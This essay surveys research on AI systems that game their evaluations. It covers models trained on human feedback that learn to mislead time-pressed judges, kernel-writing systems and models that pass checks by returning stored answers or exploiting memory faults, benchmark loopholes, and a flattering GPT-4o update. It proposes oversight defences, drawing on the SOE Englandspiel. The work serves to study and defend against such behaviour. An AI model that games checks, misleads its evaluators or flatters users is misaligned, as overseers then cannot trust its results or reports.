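If a reward model imitates people, it may also learn which errors people overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers harder for people to catch. The two tasks were answering questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

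Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

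People approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the extra approvals were not due to laziness. Some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator had written, even though training had not used those tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test.

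In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of this effect may have come from faults in the experiment. The training software had cut off each story after about a tenth of its average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

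Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by misleading the judge. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

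*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies cut off text in training and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people too busy to read them. The critics also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on those problems.

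The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes AI systems misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when the judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, as people who review AI research may often do.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in released products trained on users' reactions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

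### Programs that beat their own tests

A search can find a checker's weaknesses without learning from human judgements. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for making AI software run faster on Nvidia's chips by rewriting parts of it as kernels, small pieces of code that run directly on the chip. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the claimed speeds. Sakana AI then apologised and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results.

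The system used a kind of evolutionary search. Language models wrote a batch of kernels, a test program rejected the incorrect ones and timed the rest, and the next batch built on the successful ones. A kernel that skips the work is extremely fast, so once one got past the correctness check, the search was likely to keep it and produce more like it.

KernelBench is a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, and its test program compared each kernel's output with that of the original code. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a kernel that computed nothing could pass if the test program read its output from memory that still held the correct result.

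Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) later measured how much exploitable faults in benchmark tasks could inflate their own results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, they ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the faulty tasks. Some kernels that exploited such faults had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

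More capable models may find more of these tricks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) gave three OpenAI models 59 tasks with 40 attempts at each. In each set-up, the strongest model, GPT-5.2, produced between 104 and 139 kernels that ignored their input and returned a stored answer. The weaker models rarely did this. Once one attempt used a trick, later attempts tended to reuse it. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's average speedup fell from 5.34 times to 2.85 times when the researchers removed unacceptable kernels. Another language model made most of these exclusions, and some of the excluded kernels were valid but only called existing library code, so the figures depend partly on that model's classifications and on the rules of the task.

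When the researchers told the weakest model not to cheat, cheating fell in two set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 attempts to 95. A more structured search, which guided the model through separate stages, produced much less cheating. The researchers also calculated how fast each task could possibly run on the chip and rejected any kernel that was more than 10% faster than that limit. A model's arguments cannot affect this check, but it caught few cheats because most of them were not impossibly fast.

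Checkers with exploitable faults seem to be common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five sets used to test AI agents and found that leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of them (16%). A trial on random wrong answers could easily have missed such faults, because a random error is unlikely to exploit them. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have learned this kind of cheating in training and that evaluators need to look for loopholes in their tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had made extensive efforts to learn how it was scored.

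Sometimes a system can pass the check only by cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much higher rates of cheating on programming problems with ambiguous instructions, though it identified only nine such problems. In some, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, or contradicted the instructions. Similarly, the model that Wen and colleagues trained on shortened stories could rarely earn its reward by answering correctly. An overseer who finds a lot of cheating should probably first check whether the task is possible.

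### Messages written to be believed

Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) received messages that an opponent had written to be believed, whereas the Germans did not write their Enigma messages to pass Bletchley Park's tests. SOE sent agents and weapons to resistance groups in occupied countries, and its radio operators included security checks in their messages. These were deliberate errors, known only to the operator and London, which the operator could leave out if the Germans captured him and made him transmit.

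On 6 March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator in the Netherlands, and persuaded him to continue sending messages under their control. He left out his security checks, but London accepted the messages as genuine and agreed to requests for more agents and supplies. The Germans met the agents and supplies as they landed. Lauwers also worked the letters CAU and GHT into his messages, without effect. Other captured operators left out their checks too. The Germans called the operation the *Englandspiel*, or England game. They captured 54 agents sent from England, and only four survived.

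Staff who did not want to believe that an operator had been captured could blame a missing check on carelessness, and for a single message this was plausible. Suppose a free operator forgot the checks in 10% of messages and a captured one left them out in 80%. One omission would multiply the odds of capture by eight, or 9 decibans. If one operator in ten was in German hands, the omission would raise the probability of capture to almost 50%. A second omission from the same man would add less than another 9 decibans, because a careless operator might forget every time. But one man's carelessness could not explain missing checks from several operators.

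A useful rule would have set out in advance what staff should do about a missing check. At a minimum, it should have barred them from sending anyone to a landing place arranged over that radio until they had confirmed, by a route the Germans did not control, that the operator was free. It would also have been wise to give the decision to someone outside the section that ran the Dutch network, which had the most to lose by admitting that the network had failed. Such a rule would sometimes have left a free but forgetful agent without supplies, a much smaller loss than sending more agents to be captured.

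Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, found another sign in the Dutch messages, which contained no coding mistakes, although real agents working in fear and haste made them all the time. He sent one operator a deliberately garbled message that an ordinary agent could not have deciphered but an expert German codebreaker could. The operator replied. Unlike in a usual test, success was the suspicious result. An overseer can do the same by setting an impossible task. In Vaid's experiments with a faulty test, for instance, a program could pass only by cheating.

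Marks's superior told him not to discuss the matter. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, but no one acted on them for months. Two captured agents escaped that autumn and eventually reached London with the truth. Their account was independent of the radio traffic Marks suspected, but the Germans had already used that traffic to call them traitors. The British believed the message and imprisoned them.

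The same precautions can be useful even if AI systems are not enemies. If a kernel passes its tests but fails on new inputs, an overseer could set aside every candidate from the same search until the cause is found, because related candidates may have inherited the fault. Treating the failure as harmless should require evidence from outside the system, not just an explanation from the model that wrote the kernel.

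### Recovering an error rate

An exact checker, such as a sound proof checker, largely avoids the problem, because its false-pass rate stays at zero however hard developers train against it. Some evidence suggests that training on an accurate reward is safer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for actually being correct, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. A badly worded formal statement is still a risk, especially if the AI system writes it, because developers may end up selecting for statements that are easy to prove.

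Overseers can also withhold some checks from training. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends testing kernels on input sizes that the published test does not include, and rejecting any that pass only on the published sizes. This works best if the withheld check is of a different kind from those used in training. The evaluators in the programming study wrote tests that the model had never seen, but they were simple tests like the ones it had trained on, and some wrong programs passed them all. A withheld check also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly choose the version that does best on it, because they are then optimising for that check too.

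Fresh tests after the search has ended can make the failure rate calculable again, at least for programs. Suppose an overseer tries the finished program on 300 new inputs drawn at random from real use. If it handles all of them correctly, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of such inputs. This holds however intensively the search selected the program, because it could not have selected for inputs that nobody had drawn yet. But this 1% limit does not apply to unusual inputs, and the overseer must know the right output in each case. When Lange and colleagues tried some of their kernels on new input sizes, two simple kinds lost some of their speed, while a more complex one kept it.

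When a program cannot test the answers, experts can check a random sample of those that passed. In the example of the trained system, half of the passing answers were wrong, so the chance that 20 sampled answers would all be right is about one in a million. Even a sample that small would show that the 1% rate was false. The overseer would need a new sample whenever the system changed. But if the experts overlook the same errors as the checker, the sample will appear free of errors, however large it is.

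Another approach is to train systems to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one to write incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People under time pressure, who had taken no part in the training, became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's.

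This gives some reason for optimism, but training a model to get its solutions accepted can apparently make them clearer or more misleading, depending on whether the training also rewards correctness. Developers must therefore know during training which solutions are correct. For open research questions, they would have to train on solved problems and hope that the clarity carried over.

The sneaky model may be just as useful to an overseer, because it supplies errors selected to pass the check, which a trial on random mistakes leaves out. If it got 30% of its wrong answers past a checker, a pass would provide about 5 decibans of evidence instead of the 20 implied by a 1% rate. Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to tests for AI agents, alternating between attempts to cheat and repairs to the test. The 30% would still come from testing against one model, and a more capable system, or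 the same one with more attempts, might find errors that the sneaky model had missed.
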